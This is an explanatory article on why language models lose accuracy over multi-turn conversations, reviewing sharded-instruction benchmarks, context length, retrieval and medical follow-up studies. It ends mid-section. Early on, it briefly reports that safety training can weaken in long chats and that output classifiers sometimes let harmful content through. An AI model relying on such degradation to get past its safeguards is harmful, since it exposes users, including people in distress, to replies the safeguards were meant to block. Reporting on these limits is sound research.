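# How language models lose accuracy and safeguards over long conversations

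## What changes for a language model as a conversation gets longer?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are built on these models. Their answers can become less accurate as a conversation gets longer. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average drop of 39% when a user supplied the details of a task over several turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply) instead of in one message. A retest of newer models put the drop at 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Safeguards, the measures meant to prevent harmful replies, can also weaken. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts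 of a model's safety training "may degrade" in long interactions. Evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other, because the loss of accuracy already appears in conversations of two turns, while OpenAI was writing about chats of many messages.

### One text, read again before every reply

For each reply in a chat, software joins all the messages so far into one string, with markers that show who wrote each part, and the model continues that string. Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens*, a course page from a company that hosts open models, says the model "reads it in full every time". OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each request as "independent and stateless". If a developer wants the model to take earlier messages into account, the input has to include them again, along with the model's own replies.

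In symbols, let $s$ be the instructions that come before the conversation, $u_i$ the user's $i$-th message and $a_i$ the model's $i$-th reply. Before reply $t$ the model receives

$$x_t = (s, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, u_t)$$

and draws its reply from a probability distribution $p_\theta(a \mid x_t)$. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training set. They stay the same from the first turn to the last. So if a model behaves differently at turn 100 than at turn 1, the cause lies in $x_{100}$, or in the randomness with which models pick their words.

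In an example adapted from OpenAI's guide, a user asks for a joke, then another, then an explanation of why it is funny. The opening instructions take up 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), each user message 10 and each reply 50. These figures are invented, and real ones vary enormously.

| Turn | What the model reads before it replies | Tokens read | Share the model wrote itself |
|---|---|---|---|
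| 1 | Instructions, first request | 210 | 0% |
| 2 | All of the above, first joke, second request | 270 | 19% |
| 3 | All of the above, second joke, third request | 330 | 30% |
| 100 | Instructions, 100 requests, 99 replies | 6,150 | 80% |

At turn 3, the model can explain the joke only because the joke is in its input. An error in the first reply likewise becomes part of the input to every later reply, in the same format as a correct statement. As the conversation grows, the opening instructions shrink from 95% of the text to about 3%. Their influence need not shrink in proportion, because a model can give one short instruction more weight than pages of chat.

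Providers use caching to avoid some of the repeated computation, but cached text still counts as part of the input, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. Some models also write private reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's newer models keep earlier reasoning in the input by default, and its older ones drop it.

### The context window and the system prompt

A model's context is all the text available to it when it writes a reply, and the context window is the maximum length of that text, including the reply. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) notes that the first version of ChatGPT had a window of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, so it lost access to earlier material after a handful of exchanges. Anthropic lists a million tokens for its current models. Very long conversations are therefore a fairly recent problem. Early ChatGPT could not still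 be influenced by something it had written two hundred messages earlier, because that text was no longer in its context.

A long enough conversation will fill even a large context window. Anthropic's developer API rejects input that is too long. Chat applications may instead drop the oldest messages, and developers can turn on "compaction", which replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary. After either change, the model no longer reads the full transcript that the user can see, which makes claims about what a model does "after 500 messages" harder to interpret.

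The instructions at the start, $s$ above, are the system prompt. The operator, the company or developer who builds a product on the model, usually writes it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, gives the example of an airline that uses the system prompt to tell its customer-service assistant not to discuss current weather, presumably so that customers don't take its remarks as a forecast of delays. Users often cannot see the system prompt. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* shows an example session with the company's programming tool in which a hidden system prompt of about 4,200 tokens loads first.

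### How a model learns to be an assistant

Pre-training produces a "base" model that continues any text, so it might well follow a question with five more questions. Post-training then trains it to answer. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes the basic step as further training on data formatted as a sequence of messages, and adds that a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens" to the model afterwards.

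Most companies publish little about their training methods, so Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, is a useful example. Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* lists three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict good existing replies. Direct preference optimization then shifts the model's parameters towards the better of two replies to the same conversation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, which are scored, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, by the developer who led the coding work, describes the data used for programming. Fine-tuning used problems paired with Python solutions, while reinforcement learning used problems paired with test cases, and the model had to write the program.

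Language models also learn safety behaviour from their training data. Claude's, for instance, includes conversations where Anthropic's constitution might be relevant, replies in line with the constitution's values, and rankings of possible replies, much of it written by Claude models, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*.

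### Safeguards inside and outside the model

Developers can also put safeguards outside a model's training. OpenAI's August 2025 post describes several layers in ChatGPT. Since early 2023, the company has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and steer users in distress towards help. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) also check for replies that violate the safety training, and the system blocks those replies automatically. During very long sessions, the application prompts people to take a break. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's specification of good behaviour covers the model, while users interact with a larger system that includes monitoring, policy enforcement and features such as memory.

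These layers need not respond to length in the same way. Trained behaviour depends directly on $x_t$, so anything that accumulates in the conversation can affect it. A classifier is a separate program, and the history can affect it only through the part it reads. Classifiers can also fail, and OpenAI reports that its own sometimes underrated the severity of content and let it through. A break reminder is designed to appear only once a session has run long. Experiments that send conversations straight to a model through a developer interface, as most academic tests do, therefore measure the trained layer. The finished product could do better than the model alone.

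### Distribution shift

One common explanation for failures of trained behaviour is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it meets in use. For a chat model the input is the whole conversation so far, $x$. Write $P_{\text{train}}(x)$ for the probability of meeting $x$ in training and $P_{\text{use}}(x)$ for the probability of meeting it in use. There is a shift when

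$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x).$$

Let $\ell(x)$ measure how bad the model's reply to $x$ is. Training lowers the average of $\ell(x)$ over $P_{\text{train}}$, but users experience its average over $P_{\text{use}}$. This could matter when a type of conversation is much rarer in training than in use. If it makes up one in a hundred thousand training examples but one in a hundred real conversations, errors on it barely affect the training average but can considerably raise the average that users experience.

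A shift does not guarantee a failure, since models handle many inputs they were not trained on. OpenAI names two difficulties: no training process can cover every situation, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, which then lead to mistakes in new situations. Because $x$ contains the whole conversation, an odd subject or an odd user can make it unusual, as can its length.

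### Four things that grow together

"A long conversation" is a loose description, because at least four quantities usually rise at once:

- the number of turns;
- the amount of text;
- how far the information needed for an answer is spread over different turns;
- the content that has built up, such as earlier mistakes, contradictory statements or a shared fantasy.

The four can change independently. The recorded dialogue that Nicholls and colleagues used in their experiments has 116 turns and about 30,000 tokens, but a user who pastes in a long report can reach the same number of tokens in the first message. A good experiment changes one of the four and holds the others constant, which is awkward to do.

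The amount of text seems the easiest change to isolate, because researchers can pad a question with irrelevant material. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that five models lost between 13.9% and 85% of their performance on mathematics, question-answering and coding tasks as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve every relevant fact. Performance still dropped when the padding was blank space, and when the experimenters hid the padding from the model without moving the relevant text.

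*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) disputes that masking isolates the effect of length. Liu hid a sentence giving a secret code in inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and varied the surrounding text while keeping the input's length and the sentence's position fixed. With neutral filler such as random words, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code at least 96% of the time. With filler in the same format as the hidden sentence, some of it giving a different code for the same item, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Masking the neutral filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points at the greatest length, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy. Liu attributes the drop to the long gap that masking leaves in the positions of the text, which the model never encountered in training. If that is right, masking measures the effect of unfamiliar input as well as the effect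 of length.

Liu's result is strong for retrieval tasks but weaker for others. The retrieval models had at most 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. On multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with neutral text, and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of blank space. So extra text can hurt reasoning, and how much depends on the text.

The length of the text seems to explain only part of the accuracy that models lose over several turns. *FronTalk* (2026) is a benchmark in which models build web pages through conversation. Cutting the context from 30,000 to 10,000 tokens raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score on one measure from 42.0 to 47.8, but the single-turn version of the task scored 76.1. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that longer context alone cannot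 account for the losses it found. The instructions for its three-turn programming tasks average only around 400 tokens. Claude Opus 4 wrote correct and secure code for 51.9% of single-turn tasks. Over three turns, it did so for 30.8% of tasks when each message added new functions, and for 47.7% when the later messages mostly asked it to reorganise code it had already written. The score fell far less in the second kind of conversation, even though it had the same number of turns and was slightly longer. The two kinds differed in how the requirements arrived, although the scoring also differed somewhat.

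Laban and colleagues test the effect of spreading information across turns. They give a model a complete instruction, the same instruction cut into pieces and listed in one message, or the pieces one turn at a time. They use the listed version to check that the rewording itself doesn't hurt performance. The turn-by-turn version still changes more than the timing, because the model replies between pieces and those replies join the context.

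In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of the model's own earlier replies. They took finished conversations of this type, kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. To test whether shorter replies explained the gain, they also repeated the word in a smaller sample until each replacement matched the length of the original. The gain in that sample was 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 with the long one, so the content of the earlier replies mattered much more than their length. The effect is modest and leaves room for other causes.

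Another way to control the content is a replay test, which gives a model a recorded conversation and scores only its next reply. *TurnWise* (2026) uses earlier replies written by a strong model, so differences in the final reply cannot come from differences in the history. Nicholls and colleagues replay none, 50 or all 116 turns of a conversation with a deluded user. Turns, text and delusional content all increase together, so their design cannot separate the effects of each. Their results do rule out the idea that length affects every model in the same way, since the same transcript made some models' replies riskier and others' safer. Because another model wrote the recorded replies, these tests miss any problems that the tested model's own earlier replies would have caused.

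## How much accuracy is lost when instructions arrive over several turns?

People often start with an underspecified request, one that leaves out details the model needs to answer correctly, and add the details as they go. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators had to convey complete instructions to a model through a chat interface but revealed the whole instruction only 34% of the time. Most benchmarks, however, give the model the complete task in the first message. Multi-turn benchmarks existed before 2025, but most treated each turn as a separate subtask with its own answer, so they could not measure how much accuracy a model loses when a single task is spread over several turns.

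In a 2025 paper, Laban and colleagues turned existing single-message tasks into conversations. Each task has the same correct answer in both versions, so the scores are directly comparable.

### Cutting an instruction into pieces

One maths problem in the dataset concerns Jay, who is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to reach 60. Eight melt each hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and Jay needs five hours. The "sharded" version presents the same facts in five pieces, or shards. The last column below, which is not part of the dataset, gives the answer a solver could reach from the facts given so far.

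| Shard | What the user reveals | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wants to know when Jay will be ready for the fight | None |
| 2 | Jay's opponent is his sister | None |
| 3 | His rate is 20 snowballs an hour | None |
| 4 | His target is 60 | 3 hours |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours |

A model that settles on three hours after the fourth shard has to drop that answer when the fifth arrives.

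An instruction consists of a main aim $g$ and details $c_1, \dots, c_m$ that together determine the correct output. A valid sharded version is a list of shards $(s_1, \dots, s_k)$ that preserves the aim and all the details. The first shard states the aim. The others must make sense in any order, and each should introduce one detail in wording close to the original.

A language model did the splitting and rewording. The researchers then ran ten trials with the original instruction, ten with the shards listed in a single message, and ten with the list shuffled. They kept an instruction only if

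$$P_{\text{list}} \geq 0.8\,P_{\text{full}} \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{shuffled}} \geq 0.8\,P_{\text{full}},$$

where $P$ is the average score. This removes cases where the rewording lost information. Two of the authors also reviewed every surviving instruction by hand, and merged or edited shards that no real user would plausibly send.

### The simulated user

A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has the whole instruction and the conversation so far. In each turn it reveals at most one shard, picking the one that fits best and rewording it slightly. If the tested model asks how fast Jay works, for example, the simulated user can answer with the shard that contains this detail. The researchers didn't tell the tested model that details were missing or that more messages would follow, because they wanted to measure its default behaviour.

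Another program based on GPT-4o-mini classifies each reply as a question, a refusal, a hedge, or an attempted answer, and extracts any attempted answer for scoring. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the shards run out, and the model receives the score of its best attempt. This rule favours the sharded conversations, since a model with five turns can make five attempts, and a lucky early guess counts. Laban and colleagues checked a sample of conversations by hand and judged about 98% of them valid, so faults in the simulation explain very little of the drop.

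The experiment covered six tasks, with 90 to 120 instructions each. Four have right-or-wrong answers: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools and solving maths problems. The other two, captioning tables and summarising about twenty documents, are scored from 0 to 100. The experiment included fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among the best available at the time. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each of three formats: whole ("full"), with the shards listed in one message ("concatenated") and with one shard per turn ("sharded").

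The total was more than 200,000 simulated conversations, at a cost of about $5,000. No task needed more than 20,000 tokens of context and most fitted within 8,000, so these conversations were far shorter than the models could accept.

### Where the 39% comes from

GPT-4.1's results show how the calculation works. The last column divides the sharded score by the full score.

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Share kept |
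|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 75% |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 49% |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 66% |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 52% |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 77% |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 50% |
| Mean | 76.2 | 74.1 | 49.0 | 62% |

For each model, Laban and colleagues average the shares:

$$r = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{P_{\text{sharded},k}}{P_{\text{full},k}}.$$

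GPT-4.1 kept 62% of its performance by this measure. The mean over all 15 models is 61%, hence the average drop of 39%. (Two models could not fit the summary task into their context windows, so their averages cover five tasks.)

The 39% is therefore a mean of relative drops, which gives every task equal weight whatever its starting score. GPT-4.1 lost 47 points on database queries and only 13 on summaries, but each counts as a loss of about half. Someone who cares about the number of extra wrong answers may prefer the drop in points, which averaged 27 for GPT-4.1.

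The paper's introduction also mentions a fall from 90% to 65%. That is a loss of 25 points, or a relative loss of 28%, so it can't be the same measure as the 39%. It doesn't match the main results either, because the highest average over the six tasks with complete instructions was 78, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 39% is the better figure to quote because it follows directly from the published scores.

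Every model scored lower on every task, except that the caption score of Cohere's Command A rose slightly, from 27.7 to 27.9. More capable models did not keep a clearly larger share of their performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% and Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%. The kind of task mattered more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 78.0 to 65.6 on Python functions, but from 95.4 to 33.3 on tool calls.

Rewording explains little of this loss. With the shards listed in one message, models averaged 95.1% of their full performance. The researchers had already discarded any instruction whose listed version scored below 80% of the original, which helped raise that average. But the gap between 95.1% and the 61% in sharded conversations is much too large for this selection to explain, and both used the same selected instructions. The smallest models lost more from rewording, keeping between 86% and 92% of their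 full performance.

Not every task loses accuracy when instructions arrive over several turns. In a supplementary test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a ten-sentence German document that arrived two sentences at a time. Neither did worse than when it received the whole document at once, and GPT-4o's score rose from 35.9 with the whole document to 40.9 with the pairs. Each new pair of sentences adds to the translation without changing what came before, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. Laban and colleagues suggest that accuracy drops only on tasks where the model has to produce something new and each detail can alter all of it.

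Private reasoning before each reply didn't prevent the loss. The two reasoning models in the main experiment, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64.1% and 60.8% of their accuracy, similar to the other models. Their replies were 33% longer on average, which may have hurt them, since longer replies tend to contain more assumptions about what the user wants. With only two such models, both from early 2025, this result is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

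### Less able, or less reliable?

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same instruction can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Laban and colleagues use the ten runs to separate two kinds of decline. If $S = \{S_1, \dots, S_N\}$ are the scores from $N$ runs of one instruction, they define

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

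$P$ is average performance. $A$, or aptitude, estimates how well the model does on its best runs. $U$, or unreliability, is the gap between its good and bad runs. All three are computed for each instruction and then averaged over instructions.

Aptitude was 16% lower on average in the sharded condition than in the full condition, while unreliability was 112% higher. In sharded conversations, a model's good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly became less reliable and only slightly less able.

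How far does that conclusion depend on the metric? Suppose a model attempts one pass-or-fail instruction ten times and passes nine. In order, its scores are one 0 and nine 100s. With linear interpolation, a common way to compute percentiles, the 10th percentile of ten scores lies nine tenths of the way from the lowest to the second lowest, so it is 90. The 90th percentile is 100, which makes unreliability 10. Other counts give:

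| Passes out of 10 | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 8 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unreliability jumps from 10 to 100 when a model drops from nine passes in ten to eight. Further drops, down to two passes, lower only the average, so a model that went from eight passes to two on every instruction would lose three quarters of its accuracy with no change in aptitude or unreliability. Because two passes in ten are enough for perfect aptitude, most moderate losses will be counted as unreliability. This affects four of the six tasks. The other two, captions and summaries, have graded scores that allow finer distinctions.

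On pass-or-fail tasks, if each run of an instruction succeeds independently with probability $p$, then $p$ determines both the average and the spread, so the instruction has no separate "reliability" to measure. The metrics can still show how failures are distributed across instructions. Laban and colleagues give an example with ten instructions, where a model that receives them in full always solves nine and never solves the tenth, for an average of 90. If the average falls to 60 in conversation, the model might always solve six instructions and never solve the other four, which gives an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Or it might solve nine of them six or seven times out of ten, which gives an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 90.

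The real results are closer to the second pattern, because models mostly failed some of the time on instructions they could solve, rather than every time on a fixed subset. So a user whose conversation has gone wrong may well succeed by starting again, as the researchers recommend. But someone who asks only once gets a correct answer less often, and could reasonably call the model less able.

Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, doesn't fix the problem. When Laban and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0, GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions fell from 17.8 to 2.8. In sharded conversations it fell only from 41.0 to 29.7, even with the simulated user's temperature also at 0. Models still vary slightly at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

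### Two turns are enough

Revealing one small fact per message may seem unnatural, so Laban and colleagues tested whether it caused the drop. They took 31 instructions with eight shards each and merged the shards into progressively fewer pieces. With instructions split across two messages instead of one, GPT-4o's aptitude fell from 100 to 87 and its unreliability rose from 19 to 49. GPT-4o-mini's aptitude fell from 90 to 68 and its unreliability rose from 32 to 45.

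The researchers conclude that the number of pieces matters little once there is more than one. That seems slightly too strong, since GPT-4o's unreliability rose further, to 71 with eight pieces. These instructions were also more complex than average, so splitting a simple request in two may well have a smaller effect. Still, the experiment makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to an unrealistic setup in which tiny facts arrive one at a time.

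The researchers call their work a controlled stress test and list three main limits: the users are simulated, the tasks all have analytical solutions, and everything is in English text. We don't yet know whether models lose accuracy in the same way in creative writing or in other languages. The researchers expect real conversations to go worse, because their simulated user states the aim at the start, eventually supplies every detail, and never misunderstands the model or gives up in frustration. This is plausible but not certain, because a real user can also say what is wrong with a bad answer, which the simulated user rarely did.

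### Where newer models stand

The paper won an Outstanding Paper award in April 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. According to *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026), the award committee discussed the paper's "dated models" but considered its conclusions still relevant to current ones. Later tests mostly support this view, though the size of the drop in accuracy varies greatly with the model and task.

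The closest comparison comes from Li and colleagues, who ran five models on 627 instructions from the same six tasks. The table gives the full score minus the sharded score on a scale from 0 to 1, with each task weighted equally.

| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.137 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.224 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's gap is about 30% smaller than that of GPT-4o, a much older model from the same company. So newer models have made some progress, but they still lose a lot of accuracy. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete instructions but not the smallest gap, which again suggests that doing well on single messages doesn't guarantee doing well in conversations.

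These gaps are absolute, so they aren't comparable with the 39%. The studies also score differently, since Li and colleagues mark only the final answer, while Laban and colleagues credit the best attempt. Final-answer scoring should make the gap larger, because it gives no credit for a correct answer that the model later changes. Yet GPT-4o's gap was 28 points in the 2025 data and 19 in the newer test, so other changes must have outweighed the scoring rule. For instance, Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and generated new conversations. Their cap of 1,000 tokens per reply may also have cut some answers short. Because of these differences, it is fairer to compare models within each study than across the two.

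Losses varied by task as well. Scores for tool calls and database queries fell in all five models, while results for code and maths depended heavily on the model. Summary scores were the most stable, although GPT-4.1's fell by about half in its 2025 results. Summaries may have been more stable partly because their scores start low, which leaves few points to lose.

Recent evidence on reasoning is more favourable. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of dialogue understanding, compares models with their reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning raised scores in all five model families that offer the choice, by between 7.1 percentage points for Kimi K2.5 and 14.0 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. It helped least when the model was supposed to hold back from acting. Both modes were tested in conversation, and reasoning might have raised single-message scores too, so the comparison doesn't show whether it narrowed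 the gap between the two.

Small models can still lose far more than the average. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen models on maths problems, one with 1.5 billion parameters and the other a reasoning model with 4 billion. Before retraining, the models' accuracy fell by 19.4 to 64.9 percentage points. The test repeated the question with each new fact, so forgetting the question does not explain the drops.

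### When the user's request changes

In the sharded conversations the user wants the same thing throughout, but real users change their minds and move on to new tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations with three kinds of change. A user looking for a restaurant in New York might add that they are vegan (a reveal), switch the location to Brooklyn (a revision), or ask the model to book a table instead (a task switch).

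To keep the scoring objective, each test conversation was built backwards from an existing benchmark question. By the last turn, the user's request always matches the original question in every detail, so the original answer still applies. In earlier turns, the user gives invented details and later corrects them, or asks for a related task first. The main test used two changes of each kind, over up to seven turns.

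All nine models did worse on maths, with relative drops between 16% and 23%. GPT-5.5 scored 99.0% on primary-school problems given in a single message, but 80.5% when the instructions arrived over several turns. Drops on database queries ranged from 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 30% for DeepSeek V3.2. Drops on search tasks ranged from 5.5% for Kimi K2.6 to 71% for Mistral Large 3.

Tack and colleagues also tested the changes separately, which shows how much of the damage comes from gradual revealing alone. These are GPT-5.5's scores:

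| Conversation | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two task switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Two of each | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

On maths, GPT-5.5 lost three points when details were revealed gradually, and the older GPT-5.1 lost only one. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4.1 lost 21 points on problems from the same collection. The newer models probably handle gradual instructions better, but the newer test is also milder, since it holds back details for only two later turns. Accuracy on maths and database queries fell much more when the user switched tasks. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after two reveals and 82% after two switches. So part of the problem is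 that the model misidentifies the current task.

Revealing the instructions gradually lowered GPT-5.5's search score from 65 to 46, the largest loss in the table from any one kind of change. Oddly, the score was higher, at 57, when the conversation also contained revisions and switches. With 100 questions per task, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so chance could explain much of that 11-point difference, but it is less likely to explain the 19-point fall from 65.

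The software results need more caution. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero in the combined conversations, after scoring between 56% and 84% on single messages. Tack and colleagues report that several models, including GPT-5.1, reached the limit of 100 tool calls per turn. The researchers had raised the limit to 200 for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, which reached 100 more readily, and DeepSeek's score did not fall. A zero here means that the model didn't finish within the limit, which is still a failure for the user but a different one from a wrong answer.

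Harder problems may widen the gap. Some database questions come with a hint that supplies specialist knowledge, and removing it lowered GPT-5.5's score by 3.6% in single messages and by 9.0% in changing conversations. If this holds more widely, tests built on primary-school maths will understate how much accuracy models lose on difficult work.

### Questions that need documents

Many products search a collection of documents before the model replies (retrieval-augmented generation). When a question is split over several turns, each fragment becomes a search query, which could reduce accuracy in another way. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested this with 750 questions that require several facts, ten models and seven retrieval methods, plus a condition with no documents. They simulated 1.5 million conversations and scored answers from 0 to 100 by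 their word overlap with the reference answer.

Models with retrieval lost 11.7% of their score on average when the search query included all the user's messages so far, and 16.3% when it included only the latest. Both losses are much smaller than 39%, but the tasks are different. Without documents, scores fell from 23.0 to 19.0, or 17%.

Handa and Azad split the total loss into two parts:

$$P_{\text{full}} - P_{\text{sharded}} = (P_{\text{full}} - P_{\text{concat}}) + (P_{\text{concat}} - P_{\text{sharded}}).$$

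The first bracket shows the effect of rewording the question as a list of clues, and the second shows the further effect of spreading those clues over several turns. BM25, which matches keywords, lost 11.7 points from rewording but regained 5.2 when the clues were spread out, because several searches found passages that the single reworded query had missed. HippoRAG, which first uses a language model to pick out names from the query, lost only 1.4 points from rewording but another 3.4 from spreading the clues over turns.

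Even without any documents, rewording lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, while splitting the question across turns lowered it by only 1.5. In Laban and colleagues' data, rewording accounted for about 5 percentage points of a 39% drop. There is good evidence that the turns caused most of the loss on their six tasks, but this does not hold for every kind of question. Any study that compares only full and sharded versions risks attributing to the turns a loss that the rewording caused.

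Spreading the instructions over several turns still lowered accuracy in itself. Handa and Azad compared pairs of runs in which both the full and the sharded version had retrieved every passage needed for the answer. The sharded version scored 11.6 points lower because the models failed to combine the evidence they had.

The loss varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Luna had the best scores in both conditions but lost 5.4 points on average, while Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7. Across all models, unreliability rose by 47% and aptitude fell by 1.9 points, the same pattern as in 2025. However, the newer figures use percentile metrics that are only similar to the 2025 ones, and five runs per question instead of ten.

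### Real patients' follow-up questions

All of these conversations are artificial. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) used real ones from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer patients' questions. They gave five models the patients' messages from 238 threads, one message at a time. GPT-4o then graded each reply against the physician's, giving 100 for a correct reply, 50 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one.

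GPT-5 averaged 75.2 on the opening question, 64.3 in the second turn and 59.0 in the third. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell further, from 72.3 to 47.3, and the other three models also declined. The losses came early. GPT-5 scored 61.4 in the fourth to sixth turns, slightly above its score in the third.

This looks like the sharded result with real people, but the questions change from turn to turn, and follow-ups may be harder. To check, Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier replies with the physicians' own. If the models' earlier mistakes had caused the decline, scores should have recovered. GPT-5's third-turn score fell from 59.0 to 50.0, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also did worse. Only Claude Haiku improved by a statistically significant amount, from 47.3 to 50.8 in the third turn. Munnangi and Savage conclude that harder questions are the main cause of the decline.

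Errors also clustered. GPT-5 gave a wrong reply 38.6% of the time after another wrong reply, but only 6.3% of the time after a correct one. One mistake may lead to the next, or some patients' problems may be hard throughout. The experiment with physicians' replies makes the second explanation more likely for GPT-5.

The replacement experiment changed the length and style of the history as well as its accuracy, since the physicians' replies averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386. A model might copy the short style and leave out a warning that the grader was looking for. The experiment also can't distinguish the difficulty of the question from the difficulty of combining details scattered over several messages, because the patient's story arrives in pieces in both conditions. Separating the two would require rewriting each follow-up as a complete question that includes the relevant history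 and giving it to the model in a single message.

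## Why do models fail to recover from an early mistake?

In one of the sharded maths problems, the model must work out the total calories in 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins. A normal roll has 600 calories, a normal muffin has 450, and the mini versions have a third as many. The correct total is 200 × 200 + 300 × 150 = 85,000. Laban and colleagues show a run in which Llama 3.1 8B received these facts over six turns and answered 45,000.

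| Turn | What the user reveals | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wants the total calories in Andrew's pastries | Invents four pastries, such as a 250-calorie chocolate croissant |
| 2 | 200 mini cinnamon rolls | Adds them as a fifth type and guesses 85 calories each: 17,000 |
| 3 | 300 mini blueberry muffins | Adds a sixth type and guesses 120 calories each: 36,000 |
| 4 | A mini pastry has a third of the normal calories | Recalculates the four invented pastries |
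| 5 | A normal cinnamon roll has 600 calories | Corrects the rolls to 200 each: 40,000 |
| 6 | A normal muffin has 450 calories | Corrects the muffins to 150 each and answers 45,000 |

By the last turn the model had worked out both halves of the answer but never added them together. Laban and colleagues blame the pastries the model had invented, which created needless work until it lost track of the request for a total. That is plausible, but the invented pastries don't appear in the final number, and the model might have left out the rolls anyway.

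### Four behaviours that accompany failure

A single transcript can't settle the cause, so Laban and colleagues searched the logs of their main experiment for patterns. They describe four.

Models often attempt a full answer before they have the facts. In four of the six tasks they usually did so in the first turn, so early and late attempts can be compared only on the other two, maths and Python functions. On those, conversations averaged 30.9 points when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher when their first attempt came late. Missing facts alone can't explain the gap, because a model that answered early could try again once it had every detail, and its best attempt counted. But the gap may overstate the harm of answering early. A correct answer ends the conversation, so if the researchers measured timing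 against the turns that actually took place, every correct first attempt fell in the last turn and counted as late.

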